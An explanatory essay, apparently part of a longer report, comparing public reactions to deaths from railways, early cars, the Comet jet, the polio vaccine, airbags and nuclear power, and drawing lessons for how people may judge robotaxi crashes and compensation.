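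The policy changed after a crash near Armagh, in Ireland, on June 12, 1889. A crowded Sunday school excursion train stalled on a steep slope, and the crew divided it to take the front part ahead. The brakes on the rear part were too weak to hold it, and it rolled back into the next train, killing 80 people. Eleven weeks later, Parliament gave the Board of Trade the power to impose all three of the inspectors' measures. Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, traces the automatic brakes on today's trains to the Armagh inquiry.

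Engineers already understood the safety measures before the Armagh crash, and some companies had adopted them. Public horror at the crash gave Parliament a reason to make the remaining companies do the same. A strong reaction to one crash can therefore save lives, provided that investigators have already worked out what needs fixing.

### Children's deaths and the Cincinnati vote

Motor cars met much more hostility than trains had. In *Street Rivals*, a history of how cars took over American city streets, Norton (2007) writes that well over 210,000 Americans probably died in traffic accidents from 1920 to 1929, three or four times as many as in the previous decade. About three-quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians. Half of the pedestrians were children under 16, according to 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*, a programme featuring an interview with Norton.

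Cities mourned these children publicly. Floats in safety parades showed cars as demons, and bereaved parents dedicated monuments to their children. *Anti-Automobile Age* (2011) quotes Norton as saying that people honoured the mothers as "white star" or "gold star" mothers, like the mothers of soldiers killed in war.

People mostly blamed the drivers. They saw the street as a place to walk and play as well as a place for traffic, and held anyone who drove faster than a horse responsible for the consequences. A safety expert complained in 1923 that juries wanted to make the car's owner pay "irrespective of responsibility for the particular accident". Rachlinski and Wistrich's experiments found a milder form of this tendency in the judges who were harsher on self-driving taxis.

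In Cincinnati, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a law requiring every car to have a governor, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 mph. Voters rejected the law in November 1923 by 92,427 to 14,012, so only a third as many people voted for it as had signed the petitions.

Money was one reason. Opponents raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors, while supporters had $1,392.66, all from one manufacturer, who had once hit a child with his car, according to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*. The opponents bought full-page advertisements warning that the law would put a wall around the city and ruin its trade. They also objected that a driver could still speed downhill in neutral. Supporters said the law would save children's lives. It is impossible to tell how much the advertising mattered, since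 some people sign petitions without much thought, but almost every civic organisation in the city opposed the law, from the Chamber of Commerce to the Central Labor Council.

### Jaywalkers and accident statistics

The vote frightened the car industry, even though the industry won. Norton argues that the industry learned from it to change people's ideas about what streets were for. One of its tools was the word "jaywalker", from "jay", an insult for an unsophisticated country person. In safety campaigns, Boy Scouts handed out cards to tell people they were jaywalking, and at a New York parade a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown playing a jaywalker. In Los Angeles, where the local automobile club led the campaign, police blew whistles at people who crossed in the wrong place so that bystanders would laugh at them.

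The industry also tried to change how newspapers reported accidents. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, gave newspapers blank forms for recording accidents. It used the completed forms to decide who was to blame, then sent the papers its statistics and safety advice. Before the first forms came back, George Graham, the manufacturer behind the scheme, was already saying that pedestrians were at fault in most accidents.

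By November 1924, Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, had noticed a fashion for blaming 70% to 90% of accidents on jaywalking. He suspected the car industry's influence and warned that such figures depended on "the viewpoint of the statistician". Data on self-driving car crashes have a similar weakness, because companies write the descriptions that researchers use to judge fault. Waymo's main figures are less vulnerable because they count crashes regardless of who caused them.

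The industry criticised reckless drivers too, because it feared they would bring stricter rules on everyone else. In 1922, AAA offered $25 for the best insulting name for them. The winner was "flivverboob", which didn't catch on. Blaming careless pedestrians and drivers drew attention away from how fast cars were built to go.

By 1930, most Americans agreed that busy streets were mainly for vehicles, but the streets had not become safer. Cincinnati had 103 motor-vehicle deaths in 1923, 157 in 1929 and 201 in 1934. The national death rate fell from about 24 per 100 million miles in the early 1920s to 1.10 in 2025, but mostly after 1930, as roads, cars and medical care improved. Keeping pedestrians out of the road may have prevented some deaths, but public opinion changed before most of this improvement and so can't have been a response to it.

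The idea that people belong in the road only at crosswalks outlasted the campaign. Uber's software reflected a similar idea, since it did not allow for people crossing elsewhere, as Elaine Herzberg did. But automated cars are closer to what Cincinnati's petitioners wanted in that a company can program its whole fleet to obey the speed limit.

### The Comet

The British de Havilland Comet, which entered service in 1952, was the first jet airliner. On January 10, 1954, a Comet broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. Its operator, BOAC, stopped flying its Comets while engineers made changes to guard against the causes they thought most likely, such as fire. The engineers still didn't know the cause when flights resumed on March 23. On April 8, another Comet broke up near Naples and killed 21 people, and the British government withdrew the aircraft's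 certificate of airworthiness.

The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to imitate flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, including those the aircraft had already made. A crack had started at the corner of an opening in the metal skin. Wreckage the navy had recovered near Elba showed the same kind of failure, known as metal fatigue. De Havilland's own tests had suggested the cabin would last several times as long, but the company had first put the test section under unusually high pressure, which made the metal more resistant to fatigue.

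A public inquiry attributed the Elba crash to metal fatigue and did not find de Havilland negligent. Manufacturers learned to test whole fuselages for fatigue and to design them so that one crack would not destroy the aircraft. Airlines remained interested in jets despite several years without Comet flights. A redesigned Comet began flying passengers in 1958, but Boeing's larger 707 entered service the same month and sold far better.

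Of these cases, the Comet most resembles a self-driving fleet, because every aircraft of the same design shared the fault. It was sensible to ground them all after the first crash, but a mistake to let them fly again before anyone knew the cause. Cruise took a similar risk when it kept its cars on the road while its engineers worked on a fix.

Automated cars don't yet get the same scrutiny after a crash as airliners. Air-accident investigators look for causes and leave blame to the courts. In the United States, the NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident but only a few road crashes, such as those in Tempe and Santa Monica. For most robotaxi crashes, the public has only the company's report. Separating investigators from regulators also matters, because a regulator may have approved the thing that failed. Britain moved railway accident investigation to a separate body in 2005 partly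 for that reason.

### Deaths per mile and deaths per flight

Regulators and airlines have long measured safety as deaths per distance travelled by passengers, which makes it possible to compare planes with cars. The comparison depends on the length of the flight. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, gives the risk of dying on a nonstop flight, such as one from Boston to Los Angeles, as about the same as that of driving 12 miles. The flight is about 2,600 miles long:

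2,600 ÷ 12 ≈ 217

Flying is therefore more than 200 times as safe per mile on that route. But most of the danger is in taking off and landing, so a 300-mile flight is nearly as risky as a long one, and its advantage falls to about 25 times. Flying is much safer in both cases, but a single figure for how much safer is misleading because the advantage depends on distance.

Robotaxi figures have a similar problem. Waymo's crash rate in California would almost double if it counted only the miles driven with a passenger. That rate would be more useful for judging how much harm each passenger's journey causes, while the usual rate is better for judging how well the car drives.

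### Road deaths after September 2001

People flew less after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, despite favourable safety figures. Passengers flew 20% fewer miles on US airlines in October than a year earlier, and 12% fewer in December. Gigerenzer proposed that some people drove instead and died on the road as a result.

He compared fatal crashes in the 12 months from October 2001 with the average for the same months in 1996 to 2000, plus nine a month because 2001 had already been running slightly above average. There were 1,505 more than expected. Each fatal crash killed 1.06 people on average:

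1,505 × 1.06 ≈ 1,595 extra deaths

That is about six times the 256 people he counts as having died aboard the four hijacked planes. Other researchers got different results:

| Source | Period | Extra road deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer's first estimate | October to December 2001 | 353 |
| Gigerenzer's later estimate | October 2001 to September 2002 | 1,595 |
| Blalock and colleagues | Late 2001 | 327 a month |
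| Blalock and colleagues | Whole period of the effect | Up to 2,300 |
| Su and colleagues | October to December 2001 | No significant national increase |

The first estimate comes from Gigerenzer's *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004). *Driving fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009) allowed for trends over time, weather and road conditions, which Gigerenzer had not.

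The main challenge to Gigerenzer came from Su, Tran and colleagues, in *Driving under the influence (of stress)*. He had treated a 2.9% rise in driving in late 2001 as unusual because the rise earlier that year was only 0.9%. But American driving had grown by an average of 2.91% a year since 1970, so the later rise was normal, according to the account of the dispute in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019). Su and colleagues found a rise in deaths only in the Northeast, where driving had not significantly increased but citations for alcohol and drugs had. They suggested that stress had made people drive worse.

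They found no national increase in driving, but this is weak evidence that there wasn't one, because the test compared only nine monthly totals. Gigerenzer and a colleague later looked at each state separately and found that driving had risen more than in previous years, especially in states with more highways or cars per person. Deaths rose most where driving rose most. Ayton and colleagues treat this as support for the original theory, though stress could still have contributed.

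Extra driving probably can't account for all 1,595 deaths. Fatal crashes rose by about 4% in Gigerenzer's figures, while driving rose only about two percentage points faster than it had earlier in 2001. Either the extra miles were unusually dangerous or something else also caused deaths. National totals also can't show whether the people who died had chosen not to fly, a problem raised in a critique subtitled *An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*. Fear of flying probably did cause many road deaths, but the evidence doesn't support a number nearly as exact as 1,595.

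When fear keeps people off trains, what they do instead matters as much as the fear. After bombs on Madrid's trains killed 191 people in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but road traffic also fell and there were no extra road deaths. After the London bombings of July 2005, Ayton and colleagues found 7.1% fewer Underground journeys than they had predicted and 10.6% more cycling on the main roads surveyed. In the second half of the year, there were 214 more cyclist casualties than predicted, mostly injuries, while car casualties did not rise.

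People who avoid robotaxis after a crash could also be in more danger if they drive or take an ordinary taxi instead. But the effect would be small at present. Waymo drives 208 million miles a year. At the IIHS study's rate for city streets, human drivers would be in about 4.6 fatal crashes over that distance. If Waymo's cars are in 80% fewer fatal crashes, replacing all of those miles with human driving would add about 3.7 a year. The increase would be smaller if some passengers took a bus or train, as some would.

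### Who bears the risk

The earlier technologies differ from robotaxis in whom they endangered and in what people used before:

| Technology | Who bore most of the new risk | What it mainly replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Early railways | Passengers and railway workers | Coaches, carts and canal boats |
| Cars in 1920s cities | Pedestrians, many of them children | Walking, horses and streetcars |
| Jet airliners | Passengers and crew | Propeller airliners, ships and trains |
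| Robotaxis | Passengers and everyone else on the road | Mostly cars driven by people |

Acceptance of railways and jets is a poor guide to how pedestrians will react to robotaxis. Most people in danger on a train or plane had bought a ticket to travel, unlike someone crossing the street in front of a robotaxi.

The motor car is a better match for that problem, but it differs from the robotaxi in what it replaced. A parent in 1923 who said that cars had made the street more dangerous was right, because cars brought a new danger. Robotaxis join streets already full of cars and mostly replace human drivers. The 1920s comparison becomes stronger if robotaxis instead replace walking and bus journeys, or add many miles without passengers.

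Trains, cars and jets also offered their users much faster travel, which made the danger easier to accept. A robotaxi is no faster than a taxi with a driver. Its main benefit to people outside the car is supposed to be safety, so a death counts against the reason they were given to accept it.

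## Vaccines, airbags and nuclear power

Trains, cars and jets offered faster travel in return for some danger. Vaccines, airbags and nuclear power resemble robotaxis more closely, because each caused some deaths while preventing others. Americans kept using polio vaccine and airbags after both had killed children, but Germany closed its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident in Japan, in which radiation killed almost nobody.

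### The Cutter incident

In 1952, its worst year for polio, the United States had about 58,000 cases and more than 3,000 deaths. Jonas Salk's vaccine contained poliovirus that manufacturers had killed with formaldehyde. On April 12, 1955, researchers announced that the vaccine had worked in a huge field trial, and the federal government licensed it the same day.

Some of the first batches of polio vaccine from Cutter Laboratories, a California company, still contained live virus. *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of Paul Offit's book on the case, lists several causes, including that manufacturers did not fully understand the method used to kill the virus. Virus inside clumps of cell debris could survive the formaldehyde, and safety tests on small samples could miss it. For example, if one dose in 200 contains live virus and a laboratory tests 100 doses, it has about a 61% chance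 of missing the virus.

Roughly 400,000 people received Cutter's vaccine in ten days in mid-April, and about 120,000 of the doses were contaminated, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Most went to schoolchildren, some of whom infected their families and neighbours. The outbreak severely paralysed 164 people and killed 10. *Vaccine Hesitancy* also reports 10 deaths but says about 200 people were permanently disabled, perhaps because it includes milder cases.

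The source was unusually easy to trace. Paralysis began 4 to 10 days after the injection, typically in the arm that had received it. Idaho usually had about 11 polio cases between April and June. That year it had 88, and investigators linked 84 of them to the vaccine.

Cutter withdrew its vaccine on April 27 at the request of the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health official. In early May, he paused the whole programme while inspectors checked the other manufacturers, and vaccination began to resume later that month. Parents came back for the vaccine, and reported polio cases fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to about 5,500 in 1957. Polio epidemics vary in size from year to year, but a drop that large would have been very unlikely if most parents had refused the vaccine.

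The incident also led to stricter rules for making and releasing vaccines, and opponents of vaccination still cite it, according to *Exploring the Development of Vaccine Platforms*. *Vaccine Hesitancy* argues that the incident laid the groundwork for distrust of drug companies. That may be true, but the companies have had many other scandals since, so it is hard to say how much of the distrust began with Cutter.

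### Compensation without proof of fault

In 1958, a California jury found that Cutter had not been negligent but still had to compensate two children its vaccine had paralysed. The decision meant that even a careful manufacturer could owe large sums. By the mid-1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine had led several companies to stop selling it, and Congress worried about shortages.

People don't seem to give much weight to the danger of driving a safer product off the market when they decide how to punish a company. *Moral heuristics* (Sunstein, 2005) describes an experiment by Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov on harm from vaccines and birth control pills. In one version, a higher penalty would make companies try harder to produce safer products. In another, it would probably make the company stop selling its product, leaving only less safe ones on the market. Most participants, including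 a group of judges, set the same penalty in both versions.

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, and it began taking claims two years later. It works as follows:

1. The injured person files a claim against the government instead of suing the manufacturer.
2. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine. If a listed injury appears within the stated time, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless there is evidence of another cause. For other injuries, the claimant has to prove causation.
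3. A successful claimant receives money for medical care, lost earnings and suffering without having to show that anyone made a mistake. The 1986 law set the payment for a death at $250,000.
4. A tax on each dose pays for the awards.

Claimants can reject the decision and sue, but the law limits the grounds on which they can do so.

A similar fund for robotaxis would probably be affordable. A fleet that drives 208 million miles a year and has 80% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers would be in about 0.9 a year. If the fund paid $10 million for each one, whoever was at fault, a levy to cover it would be:

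0.9 × $10 million ÷ 208 million miles ≈ 4 cents a mile

Injuries would add to the cost. The harder problem is that a flat levy would charge careless and careful companies the same amount, so it would give them little reason to prevent crashes. Regulators could charge more to companies with worse crash records, but they would need reliable mileage data from every company.

### Airbags that killed children

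A frontal airbag has to inflate in a few hundredths of a second, so it can kill someone who is too close to it. Early American airbags were especially forceful because the rules required them to protect adults who weren't wearing seat belts. In 1983, shortly before the regulator adopted those rules, only 14% of drivers wore a seat belt.

NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* describes who was most at risk from airbags: babies in rear-facing seats, unbelted children thrown forward by hard braking, and short drivers who sat close to the steering wheel. Many died in minor crashes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Air Bags Put Women At Risk, Data Show*, by October 1996 airbags had killed 18 drivers in low-speed crashes they should have survived, and 15 were women no taller than 5 feet 5 inches.

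Airbags were still estimated to have saved far more people than they killed. In November 1996, NHTSA estimated that they had saved 1,664 lives, and it had identified 31 crashes in which one had killed a child. NHTSA's *Counts for Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* lists 296 confirmed deaths by January 2009: 191 children, 92 adult drivers and 13 adult passengers. Airbags had saved an estimated 27,022 lives by the middle of 2008, or about 91 for each person killed.

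But most of the people airbags saved were adults, while most of those they killed were children. Of the 1,664 people saved by late 1996, 1,500 were drivers. An NHTSA evaluation of crashes up to early that year found that airbags cut drivers' risk of death by about 11%. Its preliminary figures for children aged 12 and under showed a higher risk of death in cars with a passenger airbag than in cars without one. A parent who distrusted the airbag in front of a child was therefore right, even though airbags had saved many lives nationally.

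NHTSA kept airbags and changed both their design and how people used them:

- **1991:** It warned parents about using child seats in cars with airbags, two years before it confirmed the first death of a child.
- **1996:** It joined carmakers, insurers and safety groups in a national campaign to put children in the back seat, and required more prominent warning labels.
- **1997:** It changed its crash test so that carmakers could fit less forceful airbags, and let owners with good reason apply for an off switch.
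- **2000:** It ordered carmakers to develop airbags that posed less danger to children and small adults. Every new car and light truck had to meet the standard by September 2007.

Deaths peaked in 1997 at 53, including 31 children, Automotive Fleet reported. NHTSA confirmed only one in 2008.

Early warnings had not reached most parents. In 1996, 78% still thought that children aged eight or under could safely ride in front of an airbag. By 2002, only 18% did. Crash records from Florida, Maryland and Utah suggest that the change in behaviour saved lives. Between 1995 and 2001, the share of children up to age three who rode in the front seat fell from 26% to 8%, and airbag deaths in that age group fell by about two-thirds. Among children aged 8 to 12, the share fell from 39% to 35%, and deaths fell only a little.

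The new design helped too. NHTSA found that children in the front seat were 45% less likely to die in a frontal crash with the redesigned airbags than with the original ones.

NHTSA's latest estimate, as reported by IIHS, is that airbags saved 70,059 lives through 2019. NHTSA calculates this number from how much airbags reduce the risk of death, so it is not a count of identified people. The crashes that Waymo says its cars have avoided are also a statistical estimate.

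### Choosing the more dangerous airbag

The psychologist Jonathan Koehler and the marketing researcher Andrew Gershoff tested whether people would accept more danger to avoid being killed by a safety device. In an experiment from 2003, they asked participants to choose between two equally priced cars with different airbags:

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of dying from the impact of a serious crash | 2% | 1% |
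| Extra chance that the airbag itself kills the driver | None | 0.01% |
| Total | 2% | 1.01% |

Sunstein reports that over two-thirds of participants chose the more dangerous option when the safer one carried a risk of this kind. People who saw only a 2% risk and a 1.01% risk chose the lower one, so confusion about the numbers doesn't explain the result. In another version, described by Newsday, most people chose Car B after reading that the extra risk came from something other than the airbag.

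Koehler and Gershoff called this betrayal aversion, and found similar results for vaccines and smoke alarms. The Skeptical OB's *Vaccination and betrayal aversion* (2011) describes the smoke alarm scenario. One alarm cut the risk of dying in a fire from 2% to 1%, but its wiring sometimes started fires, which added 0.01%. Most people chose the other alarm, even though it left them with a higher overall risk of dying.

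In 10,000 serious crashes, 200 drivers would die in Car A and 101 in Car B. Someone who chooses Car A accepts 100 additional deaths from crash impacts to avoid one caused by an airbag. If they weigh the deaths consistently, they must count a death caused by the airbag as at least 100 times as bad:

(2% − 1%) ÷ 0.01% = 100

In the Dutch experiment by Huang and colleagues, by contrast, a death caused by a technical failure of an automated car counted at most 1.54 times as much as a death caused by a conventional car. The gap is so large that the two experiments probably measured different things. Car A removes the airbag risk completely, and people often give up a lot to reduce a small risk to zero. No policy in the Dutch experiment offered a similar way to eliminate risk. Participants in the airbag experiment may also have reacted to the idea of a deadly airbag without calculating anything.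 The factor of 100 is therefore a poor guide to how heavily people would weigh robotaxi deaths.

Sunstein thinks these choices are a mistake. In his view, punishing betrayals of trust works well as a rule for babysitters and security guards, but people are applying it to airbags, which have no intentions. People should instead choose whichever airbag gives them the lower total risk.

Koehler and Gershoff disagreed with Sunstein in a reply published with his article. They argued that when an airbag kills someone, the harm goes beyond the death, because it can also destroy the family's trust in carmakers and safety regulators and make people feel less safe in general. They accepted that it would be unreasonable to avoid betrayal regardless of the consequences.

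Their argument justifies giving such deaths some extra weight, but it's hard to see how it could justify a weight of 100, since the families of the other 100 drivers would suffer too. The lost trust would matter more if it led people to reject safety devices altogether, but then it would be better to prevent that overreaction than to choose a worse airbag.

The aversion also depends on how people imagine the harm. In five later studies, Koehler and Gershoff (2011), in *Safety First?*, found that people were more likely to choose the safer option when:

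- the device failed to act instead of actively causing harm
- they had positive images of the device
- they saw the risks in a picture
- they were choosing for someone else

Intuitive thinkers were also less averse to betrayal than other people. The result about choosing for someone else contradicts Sunstein, who had expected people to choose much the same for friends and relatives as for themselves. It also suggests that betrayal aversion comes partly from the feeling of being betrayed oneself.

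Not everyone is betrayal averse either. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) asked 56 students about gambles in which either another person or chance decided whether they got a good payout. About 45% wanted better odds when a person decided, 32% wanted better odds when chance did, and the rest treated the two the same. The students were trusting other people with a few dollars, so the results may not apply to products that can kill.

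It is unclear whether people would see a robotaxi death as a betrayal. People buy an airbag only for protection, but they take a taxi to get somewhere. A company that advertises its cars mainly as safer than human drivers makes them more like a safety device. That could make a death seem worse, though none of these experiments tested it.

### Nuclear accidents and their death tolls

Researchers usually compare the safety of power sources by deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity. A terawatt-hour is about what 95,000 American homes use in a year. In a widely cited 2007 study in *The Lancet*, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal in Europe and fewer than 0.1 for nuclear power. Most coal deaths come from air pollution during normal operation, so there is no accident to report.

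The death rate for nuclear power depends on how many people the 1986 Chernobyl accident will eventually kill. United Nations agencies projected up to 4,000 deaths among the people most exposed to radiation, while some critics' estimates reach 60,000. The world's nuclear plants have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so Chernobyl adds 0.04 to 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour. Even the higher figure is about one-fortieth of coal's rate.

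Public reactions were not proportional to the number of deaths. On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. People nearby received an average radiation dose smaller than that from a chest X-ray, and the accident is not known to have killed anyone, but about 140,000 people left the area. American utilities then ordered no new reactors for about three decades. The accident was only part of the reason, since rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand had already nearly stopped orders.

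In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami killed about 18,000 people in Japan and caused three reactors to melt down at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Japan's government has attributed one death to the radiation, that of a worker who had lung cancer. Officials attribute more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the aftermath of the disaster, including the evacuation, which forced many frail people out of hospitals and care homes. Some evacuation was sensible while nobody knew how much radiation would escape, but the evacuation killed many more people than the radiation has so far.

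### Replacing nuclear plants with fossil fuel

Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima and burned more fossil fuel. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that higher electricity prices led people to use less heating, which increased deaths in very cold weather. They estimated that these additional deaths outnumbered those from the accident.

Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and the last three in April 2023. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost production. Air pollution from the extra fossil fuel killed about 1,100 more people a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. The working paper estimated the total cost at about $12 billion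 a year, with the deaths accounting for more than 70% of it.

In the journal version of the study, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) put the cost lower, at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. The lower cost could mean fewer deaths, a lower value placed on each life, or both, so the estimate of 1,100 deaths can't simply be reduced in proportion. Any such estimate also depends on how deadly the pollution is and what would otherwise have produced the electricity. Closing a reactor causes fewer deaths if wind and solar power replace it than if coal does.

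A rough calculation shows how dangerous Germany's reactors would have to be for closing them to be worth even €3 billion a year. The world has had two accidents as severe as Chernobyl and Fukushima in about 20,000 years of reactor operation, or one in 10,000. For 17 reactors, that is a 0.17% chance each year. An accident would have to cost:

€3 billion ÷ 0.0017 ≈ €1.8 trillion

That is several times most estimates of Fukushima's cost. The calculation leaves out nuclear waste, and two accidents are too few to give a precise accident rate, but Jarvis and colleagues reach the same conclusion. They think policymakers could justify the closures only by greatly overestimating the risk or cost of an accident, and suggest that psychological biases played a part.

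### Why vaccines and airbags kept public support

| | Polio vaccine | Airbags | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main benefit | Protection from a disease parents feared | Protection in a crash | Electricity |
| Time to fix the fault | Weeks | About ten years | Years, with no clear end |
| Disclosure | Fast after the outbreak, poor before it | Early warnings that few parents noticed | Slow and sometimes misleading |
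| Compensation | Lawsuits, then a no-fault fund from 1988 | Mostly lawsuits | Pooled insurance in the US since 1957 |
| Alternative | No other vaccine | Seat belts alone | Coal, gas and renewables |

Compensation doesn't explain the difference. Parents returned to the polio vaccine more than 30 years before the no-fault fund opened, and American nuclear plants had a compensation scheme 22 years before Three Mile Island. The vaccine fund mattered because it encouraged manufacturers to stay in the market.

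Honest disclosure may have helped public trust, but the evidence is mixed. In 1954, a government scientist, Bernice Eddy, saw monkeys become paralysed after receiving samples of Cutter's polio vaccine, but her superiors did not act on her warning. The public still returned to polio vaccination. Three Mile Island's operator played down the accident at first, and Fukushima's operator took two months to admit to meltdowns. Both responses probably increased distrust, although people already dreaded nuclear power.

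A quick fix helped the polio vaccine stay accepted but wasn't essential, since the public continued to accept airbags even though children kept dying from them for years. Parents could protect their own children immediately by putting them in the back seat, whereas people who live near a nuclear plant would have to move.

The benefit and the lack of an alternative seem more important. A parent who refused the vaccine in 1955 left a child exposed to polio. Someone who opposed a nuclear plant still had electricity, and no one could identify the people who died from the extra coal smoke. But nuclear power, unlike vaccines or airbags, can also cause a catastrophe that makes a whole region uninhabitable, and three cases are too few to separate the effect of that risk from the effects of the other differences. Lost support can also return. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that about six in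 ten Americans favoured building more nuclear plants, up from about four in ten in 2020.

A technology can survive the failure of a company that makes it. Takata, a Japanese manufacturer, made airbags that could explode and spray metal fragments, and they have killed at least two dozen people. Takata pleaded guilty to fraud in 2017 for hiding test results and went bankrupt the same year. Carmakers replaced its airbags with safer ones, and nobody seriously proposed giving up airbags. Robotaxis are easier to give up, because people can go back to driving themselves or taking taxis with drivers.

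The benefit of robotaxis is also still too small for the public to see. Waymo's cars cover only about 0.006% of the miles Americans drive, so even a large reduction in their fatal crashes barely changes the national total.
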